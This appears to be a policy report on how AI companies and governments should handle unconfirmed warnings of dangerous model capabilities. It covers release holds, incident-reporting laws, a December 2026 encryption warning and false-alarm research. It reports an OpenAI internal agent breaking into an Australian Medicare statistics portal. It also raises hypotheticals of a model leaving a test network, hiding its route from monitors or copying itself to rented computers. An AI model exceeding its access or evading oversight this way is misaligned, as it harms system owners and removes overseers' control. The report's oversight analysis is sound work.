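| Wednesday, week 2 | The second team's repeat fails (13%) | The committee keeps the hold. It lets the safeguards team use the model under monitoring. |
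| Wednesday, week 3 | An outside tester's repeat also fails (3%) | The committee keeps the hold, because 3% is still above the 2% threshold. It asks outside experts to attack the new safeguards. |
| Friday, week 3 | The experts get past one safeguard | The committee renews the hold for one week so that engineers can repair it. |

On the first Friday, the committee wrote into the hold that it would end if the probability of danger fell below 2% or if the new safeguards withstood an outside attack. It included the second condition because the hold was meant to give engineers time to strengthen the safeguards. Once they have done that, further delay prevents much less damage, even if nobody has settled what the model can do. If the new safeguards withstand the attack the following week, the company can release the model even with the probability of danger at 3%.

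The hold costs nothing until the planned release date passes, so this sequence costs about $25 million for the extra week, half the cost of a two-week delay. At 3%, the new safeguards would avert about $75 million of damage on average. The extra week is worth its cost if leaving the flaw unrepaired would remove at least a third of that protection.

If both repeats had failed by the first Friday, the committee could have lifted the limits based on this warning. If the outside tester had succeeded in week 3, the probability of danger would have been 53%. The committee could then have restricted the model's hacking abilities to selected defenders and released a version with those abilities blocked, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

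The internal limits need a separate decision, because a failed repeat is evidence that the model cannot attack a network but only weak evidence about whether it stays within its instructions. If the logs showed that the model had tried to leave the test network, the committee should stop further training and investigate, even at 3%. Nothing in these three weeks would justify deleting the model.

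## When and how a company should tell the government

The hypothetical company could spend three weeks testing its model, delaying the release and repairing safeguards without telling any public authority. Existing laws would mostly allow this, because they require companies to report harm that has already happened, and the evaluator has reported only a possible danger.

### What the law requires

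The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already imposes reporting duties in California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the exact deadlines.

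| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
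| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
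| Routine reports | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Safety report by the time the model goes on the market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states define a critical safety incident as harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury that follows from theft of the model's weights or loss of control of the model. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

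New York's deadline of 72 hours is much shorter than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this a marked departure from California's law. New York's deadline is also harder to evade, because the 72 hours start once a company knows enough to have a reasonable belief, even if it puts off reaching a conclusion.

Either state can fine a developer for failing to report only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A European fine could be far larger, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. The state laws also depend on how much computing went into a model. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing than the legal threshold has no duty to report an incident, although California encourages frontier developers to do so.

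The US federal government has asked companies for early notice but has not required it. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models by national security agencies, which cannot approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

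Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to report critical incidents to a federal under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Existing state duties may not last, because a Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

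### A warning is not an incident

Suppose the invented company asks its lawyers on Monday what it has to report. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident under any of these laws. New York's "reasonable belief" standard doesn't change this, because it refers to a belief that an incident has already occurred.

California would receive a summary of risks from internal use only if the company had completed an assessment, and the summary could arrive three months later. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by release day, which would leave officials no time to prepare. The European safety report is also due around release day.

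The closest trigger is deception. If the company found in its logs that the model had hidden its route through the network from the company's monitors, this might count as an incident, because the test was not designed to provoke deception. The lawyers could still argue for weeks about whether the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

Some proposals would require earlier reports. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run project, staff would report at regular intervals and whenever the computing behind a model grew by a set amount. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a list, well before that ability was serious enough to halt development.

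The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, would do something similar for private companies. Its reportable incidents include capabilities that enable cyberattacks, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, so a developer might have to report a capability before anyone had misused it. Developers would have seven days from discovering the danger to report it, according to Capitol Releases. The fine could reach $2 million for each day of delay. In the running example, a company could still argue that one success on a faulty network is not yet a discovery.

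The cost-loss rule supports a low threshold for reporting. Suppose a report costs the company and the officials $1 million in staff time, and early notice averts 1% of the $5 billion in damage because hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences sooner. Reporting is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. This is the same threshold as for a hold and far below the 80% for cancelling the model. The company could send a report whenever its own escalation rule applied, which would be roughly once a month.

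The 1% is a guess, and the actual share of the damage that early notice would avert depends on what officials do with the report. If that share were only 0.1%, the threshold would be 20%, and the company should wait for a second positive test.

People also have less reason to fight over a low threshold if crossing it leads only to a confidential report. This matters because disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

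### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

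OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email was sent.

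The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had a written record of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

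Earlier notice could not have prevented the breach, but if OpenAI had written on 12 August, Services Australia could have started repairing the portal four weeks sooner, and other agencies could have searched their logs while the evidence was fresher. The flaw let the agent run instructions on the server without a password, and another attacker could have done the same while the portal stayed vulnerable. If no one else found the flaw in those weeks, the delay mainly damaged trust.

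The government caused part of the delay. A phone call to a staffed security desk would have avoided the wait in the inbox, and with a rule for passing such reports upwards, the news would have reached the national cybersecurity officials sooner.

California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report this breach, because no one was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. New York's law would have the same gap.

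### Why companies wait

The most defensible reason for delay is uncertainty. OpenAI had to search an enormous number of runs to find the breach, which helps explain the delay before 12 August better than the delay after it. The executives in the running example would also rather report a 3% probability in week 3 than a 7.5% probability in week 1.

Companies may also worry about liability. A report is a dated record that the company knew about a danger, and injured customers or shareholders could use it in court. California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests, but a judge could still order a company to hand over its own copy.

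A leaked report could lower a company's share price or show thieves which model is worth stealing. California limits access to reports about internal use to officials with a specific need to know. But both states can pass reports to other agencies, so a company cannot be sure who will read them. Government staff in Canberra instead feared that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

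Companies may also fear how the government will respond. A report could lead to an investigation of how they run their tests or, if the Senate draft becomes law, to an order blocking the release. In an extreme case, officials might try to take control of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act may let the president control the supply of computing and force companies to accept government contracts, although people dispute how far those powers extend.

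### Provisional reports and near misses

A company could report sooner if the law let it file a provisional report, marked as unconfirmed, without admitting that the model is dangerous or that anyone broke a rule.

American nuclear regulation already requires companies to report some problems before they have confirmed them. If a company finds a possible defect that could create a substantial safety hazard and cannot finish evaluating it within 60 days, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report that describes the problem and states when the evaluation will end. Power plants must also report within eight hours any condition that could have stopped certain safety systems from working, even if nobody needed those systems at the time. A plant can retract the report if further analysis shows that the system would have worked. Sixty days is much too long for an AI release,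 but a rule triggered by a possible defect would cover the evaluator's result.

Aviation offers a model for legal protection. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

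Confidentiality would be harder to achieve in AI because there are few leading developers. If a report described a model that solved an unusually hard network test, removing the company's name would hide little from people in the field. A company reporting on a product it sells also has more to gain than a pilot does from describing a problem as minor.

Legal protection for companies that report early should be narrow. The law could bar courts and regulators from using the provisional report itself against the company, but still let them use the logs, emails and board minutes behind it as evidence. The protection could apply only to reports sent within 72 hours of the evaluator's form, and a company that concealed results would lose it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would provide part of this protection. It would keep reports from the public and prevent a company from losing its legal privileges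 by filing one, but the Commerce Department could still use the reports to enforce the law.

Critics could reasonably object that this would shield negligence. A company might file a report, release the model anyway and later tell a court that it had kept the government informed. Victims might also lose the clearest evidence of what the directors knew.

This argument is strong against immunity for a company's actions but weaker against protecting a single document. Suppose the invented company reported the 7.5%, released the model without better safeguards, and an attacker then used it to shut down a hospital. The hospital could still obtain the evaluator's form and the record of the committee's decision. It would lose only the right to quote the report that the company sent to the government, and that report mostly repeats the form.

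California and New York already give some protection to companies that report early. Both prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest estimate of 7.5% that turns out to be wrong should not by itself lead to a fine. It is uncertain whether more protection would have made OpenAI write to Australia sooner.

### Whom to tell first, and what to say

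If a model has already entered someone's system, the company should call the system's owner and the national cybersecurity agency before it does anything else. If the danger is only a possibility, the company should report first to an agency that can test the model and keep the matter secret. In the United States, that would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with copies to the state offices if one of their deadlines might apply.

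The government has to make it easy for companies to report warnings. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know well before a crisis who will act and with what authority. They suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model.

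A channel for urgent messages can save hours. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. It began in 1959 and within a year had cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

In the running example, the first report would be due on Thursday morning, 72 hours after the evaluator filed the form. The company could attach the form and add:

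- a heading that marks the report as provisional
- the exact version of the model, where it is running and who can use it
- the interim measures in force and when they expire
- the kinds of outside organisation that might be exposed
- a contact who can answer questions at any hour, and the date of the next update

The report should leave out working attack instructions, which the company can show to officials in a secure meeting.

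The company should send an update whenever a result changes its decision or moves the estimate substantially, and at least once a week while any measure is in force. In the three-week example, officials would hear when the probability rose to 39%, when it fell to 13% and when it fell to 3%. The European code requires updates only every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and this case might be over by then. The company should also send a final report on how the matter ended, even if the warning was a false alarm, so that officials can stop preparing for it.

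The company should tell a foreign government immediately if the model has entered a system in that country. If a danger is unconfirmed, the company could give its own government a week to inform allies, then inform them itself if the model will soon be on sale in their countries. It might tell a foreign agency sooner if that agency can help determine whether the danger is real. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute could repeat the network test.

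After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries agreed on a convention that requires a government to notify other states that could be affected by a serious nuclear accident. AI has no equivalent treaty, and Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until this is clear, the company could send the British institute a summary of its finding and ask the US government for written permission to share the model.

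## What a government should do with the report

In the running example, a government official receives the company's provisional report on Thursday morning of week 1. The report puts the probability of danger at 7.5%. The official has never seen the model but can find out things the company cannot, such as whether other developers' models have begun to pass similar tests.

### The official's steps

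The times below are a proposal, fitted to a release three weeks away.

| When | Step | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday noon, week 1 | Log the report | Record the time, the model version, the 7.5% and the harmless explanation, and confirm receipt by phone |
| Thursday evening, week 1 | Assign one owner | A named official at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes the case, with a deputy for nights |
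| Friday, week 1 | Ask for access | Request the saved model, all the logs and the old network settings |
| Monday, week 2, to Wednesday, week 3 | Check independently | Government testers run the model on a network they built themselves |
| Monday, week 2 | Ask other developers | Find out whether any of their models has passed a comparable test |
| Monday, week 2 | Protect those exposed | Send hospitals and power companies advice that is useful even if the warning is false |
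| Friday, week 3 | Decide what to say publicly | Publish only if people outside could do something useful with the news |

A log lets the government learn how often reports of this kind prove correct, which no single company can learn. If companies' estimates are sound, about 4 of every 50 reports with an estimated 7.5% chance of danger should prove correct. If 15 do, companies are understating the danger, and officials should assume the risk is higher than 7.5% when a company next reports that figure.

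The report's owner is the person who must take the next step and is accountable if nothing happens. Without an owner, each agency can assume that another is handling the report. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) recall in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that legal and cultural barriers kept American intelligence and law enforcement agencies from sharing information quickly enough before the September 2001 attacks.

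The United States now has a body that could decide which agency is responsible for a report. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). Even with strong powers, a task force of senior officials would be poorly suited to handling a single test result, because someone has to do the routine work of getting the logs.

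The owner should speak to the evaluator and to the engineer who disagrees, separately and without the company's lawyers summarising their views. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that early reports of a breakthrough are hard to tell from error, and that many that make headlines fail independent testing. Their example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could work at ordinary temperatures. The official therefore only needs to arrange a test that could prove the company wrong, and does not have to decide on Thursday whether to believe it. A government tester could serve as the outside tester in the company's three-week plan, which would save a week.

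Asking other developers about a warning reveals that somebody has reported something. The official can avoid this by sending every leading developer the same short list of questions each month and requiring an answer even when there is nothing to report. If a second company replies that its model has passed a sound test of the same kind, a base rate of 5% becomes more plausible than 1%, and the invented model's single success would then mean a 30% probability of danger. The official should ask whose network the second company used, since both companies may have bought the same flawed test.

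That answer would also affect the remedy. If a rival will sell the same ability next month, delaying one release prevents little damage, and protecting hospitals and power companies becomes more important. The government can advise them without mentioning any model, because installing overdue updates, closing unused remote access and checking that backups work are worthwhile whether or not the warning is true.

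At 7.5%, the official has nothing useful to tell the public. The official should still draft a statement in the first week, because a leak could leave only an hour to write one.

### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a scale that could help officials rank reports. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses indications and warning, a method from intelligence services in which analysts list the signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. Loss of control here means that an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and people can no longer stop it or undo the results. The seven signs include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

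| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that have broken down, with harm on a large scale and few ways to contain it |

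The invented model would be at Level 0, because it attacked a network on the testers' instructions and an ability is not one of the seven signs. If the logs showed that it had taken access beyond the test's limits, that would count as a sign, but only at Level 1, because it happened in a controlled test. An official who used the levels to decide how urgently to respond would give a possible $5 billion loss the same urgency as a minor oddity in a laboratory.

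The ranking is too low because the lower levels measure how far a behaviour has spread but not how much harm it could do. This makes some sense for IST's subject, since IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually and a low first level keeps officials from raising an alarm at every new research paper. But IST also argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. On its scale, a single laboratory finding cannot rise above Level 1, however high a probability of the worst case it implies.

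In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Reversibility matters just as much at the bottom of the scale. A Level 1 finding about a model whose weights are about to be made public is more urgent than a Level 3 problem in a chatbot that its developer can switch off.

An official could keep the levels as a description of the evidence and record beside them how much harm would follow if the finding is correct and how long defenders need to prepare. For the invented model, these entries would be $5 billion and two weeks. If defenders need years, they have to start while the evidence is still at Level 1.

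### Planning for many scenarios

Capability-based planning avoids ranking threats. The "capabilities" are what a government can do, not what a model can do. Mengesha and colleagues propose it because rankings by likelihood have failed before. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what advanced AI might do.

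Planners using the method first build a library of scenarios that differ as much as possible. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, give eight combinations for each class of threat. The planners then list the capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model that is already in use. They rate each capability in each scenario on whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities, such as a "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and do not backfire.

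In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so their rankings are only illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing models in use qualified in 32%. They judged that, in most cases, a government would need to prepare beforehand to use the capability in time.

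The running example can be varied in the same way. The danger may be real or not, the harm may come from customers or from the model itself, and the company may or may not agree to wait. A staffed phone line, a secure test network and a list of contacts at hospitals would be useful in all eight combinations, including the false alarms, which a test would expose. A legal power to make the company stop would help only in the two where the danger is real and the company refuses to wait, but nothing else could replace it there. Under this method, a government would pay for the phone line and the test network first, and treat the power to halt as something it would rarely use but would need to have in place beforehand.

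The official cannot use the method to decide whether 7.5% is enough to act on, because that still requires an estimate of likelihood and a threshold. The method is more useful in the years before a report arrives. In May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin named code-breaking quantum computers as a technology that might arrive surprisingly early. Seven months later, AI threatened encryption instead, and the remedy was the standards that governments had prepared against quantum computers.

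### The encryption warning of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the American standards agency, NIST, has been publishing replacement "post-quantum" standards since 2024 that rely on different mathematics. A June 2026 executive order told federal agencies to move to them faster.

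While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some older encryption. The companies privately told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that these conversations took place in the summer and that Google, to a lesser extent, reported similar progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

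On 30 November Anthropic published a different finding, that its unreleased models had discovered a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic had already shown the work to the government and a group of independent cryptographers. The group noted that the attack would take far more computing than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Rumours were also circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption.

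Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use. It did not name the companies or the algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to list their vulnerable algorithms and identify which equipment they could not update. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly backed the move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

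On the same day, the NSA issued a second statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure. It said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

Both statements could be true. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and equipment bought today may keep the same encryption for its whole working life. Starting the change, which takes years, was therefore urgent even though nobody was about to empty bank accounts. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called it a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The two official texts made this distinction less plainly, and Geller (2026) described the resulting confusion the next day in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

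Experts guessed at the missing details, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) includes several of their guesses. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of older encryption were affected. Another expert inferred the likely weakness from the algorithms that the NSA had told operators to remove. A third passed on a source's claim that one widely used algorithm was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word in a special sense. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. The statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only the research that Anthropic had published.

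Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The official statements were only partly to blame, because investors were also reacting to the rumours and to Anthropic's paper.

On 5 December the companies and the government coordinated their messages. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses, which were unrelated to Anthropic's paper and did not affect the new standards. They withheld their methods and promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The White House shared this statement alongside one from Clayton. An American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people did not need to hoard food.

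### What worked and what did not

Early private notice worked, as far as outsiders can tell. The government had months to assess the findings and prepare guidance, and the findings stayed secret until it chose to speak. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, could then confirm that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. But outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported "promptly", because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries.

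The government also had a remedy ready, so it could tell people what to do without explaining exactly what was wrong. The remedy is not perfect, since Anthropic's paper made the company "somewhat less confident" in two of the new standards over the long run. Buyers therefore also need systems that let them replace one algorithm with another.

The public messages worked badly because the first was urgent, the second was reassuring, and the published research gave readers the wrong explanation for both. According to VandeHei, the NSA spoke sooner than even the companies had expected. That may be why the texts fitted together so poorly. Even specialist reporters gave different federal deadlines. Otto wrote that agencies must finish the change by 2030, while Matishak and Martin wrote that agencies had until 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems.

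The secrecy was also hard to maintain once the guidance was out, because a list of locks to replace is a strong hint about which locks are weak. An official who publishes such a list should assume that capable adversaries will work this out, and decide whether silence about the rest still protects anyone. Silence can also do harm. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that brings down important systems. The British agency asked organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. This was more helpful than telling everyone to hurry, because readers could tell which group they were in.

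Outsiders still don't know which algorithms are affected, how much computing power an attack would take, whether all the companies paused their work, or whether another country has found the same weaknesses.

### The government's own biases

The reassurance of 2 December rested on an assessment made "in consultation with" the companies that had found the weaknesses. Officials had to ask these companies because they knew the findings best, but the companies also sell AI models and have reasons to avoid a panic about them. An official can at least ask for the evidence behind the reassurance and have someone who doesn't work for a developer try to refute it. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to do this for the strongest models. If so, the government's independent check of those models depends on one agency's priorities.

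Those priorities conflict. The NSA looks for weaknesses in encryption so that it can read foreign messages, and it also advises Americans on how to protect their own. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and there is no public evidence that it did. He thinks the government's process for deciding when to disclose security flaws favours secrecy, and he doubts that it covers weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help make these decisions. In the running example, the same conflict could arise if the model found a new way into networks that an intelligence agency wanted to use. The owner of the report should therefore belong to an agency that has no use for the attack.

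Rivalry with China can distort a decision in either direction. Fear of theft is a reason to slow the work and keep it secret, while fear of falling behind is a reason to let it continue. Both concerns are legitimate when officials weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a measure, but neither is evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Officials may also overestimate their lead. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers in 2025 because they had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI. Chinese companies may likewise already know something that officials believe only American companies know.

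Senior officials can also fail to act on a warning that was properly delivered. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention warnings that come too early, dangers that seem improbable, and leaders who are busy with something more immediate. A warning of a 7.5% chance of a cyberattack by an unreleased model faces all three obstacles, which is a reason to let the owner take the easy steps without waiting for a minister or the president.

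### Voluntary cooperation or binding powers

The encryption case is good evidence for voluntary cooperation. The companies told the government months before the public knew, although no incident law clearly required them to, and they agreed with officials on what to publish. Companies might share less if every report could lead to an order to stop. Legislators would also have to define the dangers a law covers, and in 2025 few would have thought to include new mathematics. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

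But voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as companies want to cooperate. The administration asked for a pause, and some companies may not have complied. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers set different capability thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They expect commercial pressure to prevail over voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce companies' promises. The White House Accord is also voluntary, so it has the same weakness.

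The US government's review of new models may already be less voluntary than it looks. Officially, the security agencies' review cannot block a launch. But VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models, his sources or the legal basis, and no other outlet has confirmed the account. If he is right, the government sometimes delays or stops releases without published rules. A company that disagrees has no obvious place to appeal, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

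The invented company's figures help to show when a power to halt would matter. If the company bears only a tenth of the damage, it will hold the release without an order only above 20%. For society, including customers who have to wait, holding the release is worthwhile above 4%. An order would therefore improve the outcome only between 4% and 20%, and the first report, at 7.5%, falls in this range. At 39%, after the successful repeat, the company would hold the release without an order.

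This argument supports a power to impose short delays, but not a power to ban a model, which on the same figures would require near-certainty. A law could let the responsible agency order a halt of up to two weeks if it gives written reasons, and require a judge's approval for any extension. The agency could publish the number of orders each year without naming the models. A government could still use the power against a company it dislikes, but these limits would make that easier to notice and challenge than the informal pressure that VandeHei describes.

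A power to inspect is easier to justify because it costs far less. An inspection that cost as little as a provisional report and averted as much damage would be worthwhile above the same 2% threshold. The power would also support voluntary reporting, since companies would have less reason to understate a danger that officials could check. The main practical obstacle is skill, because inspectors who cannot run a network test would have to accept the company's account.

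Neither power would apply to a developer in another country, so a government that halts a release at home still has to protect its hospitals against models from abroad. But the powers could have mattered in the running example, where the executive in charge refused to hold the release on Wednesday of week 1. If the board committee had agreed, an official with these powers could have stopped the release, while one with only voluntary arrangements could have done no more than ask the company to reconsider and warn the hospitals.

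## How to keep warnings credible after a false alarm

Suppose that, some months after the invented company releases its model, further tests show that the model could never have broken into a properly configured network. The evaluator's warning was a false alarm, and the company lost $25 million by waiting an extra week. The next spring, a different evaluator brings the same directors a new warning. They will remember the last one, and on the company's own figures, about 12 of every 13 holds will turn out to have been prompted by false alarms.

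### Is the cry-wolf effect real?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his laboratory experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants expecting an electric shock received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before it came. Breznitz reported that false alarms affected people's fear and their protective behaviour. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If directors also decide that quickly, an earlier false alarm will do most of its damage in the first minutes after a new warning, which is a reason to agree on the first response in advance.

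About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is a large effect, but the evidence is indirect, because casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it.

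In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm rate was associated with about 2% lower odds that a person took any protective action. The researchers urge caution about this result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

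Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reported four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they had acted on warnings. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, participants mostly felt relief and gratitude. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, but 44% also said they would be more critical of it.

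*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect in a controlled experiment, which *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in detail. The analysis covered 354 students, who each decided on 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students, but for some groups it used a threshold other than 20%.

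| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Share of its warnings that were false | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Students' trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

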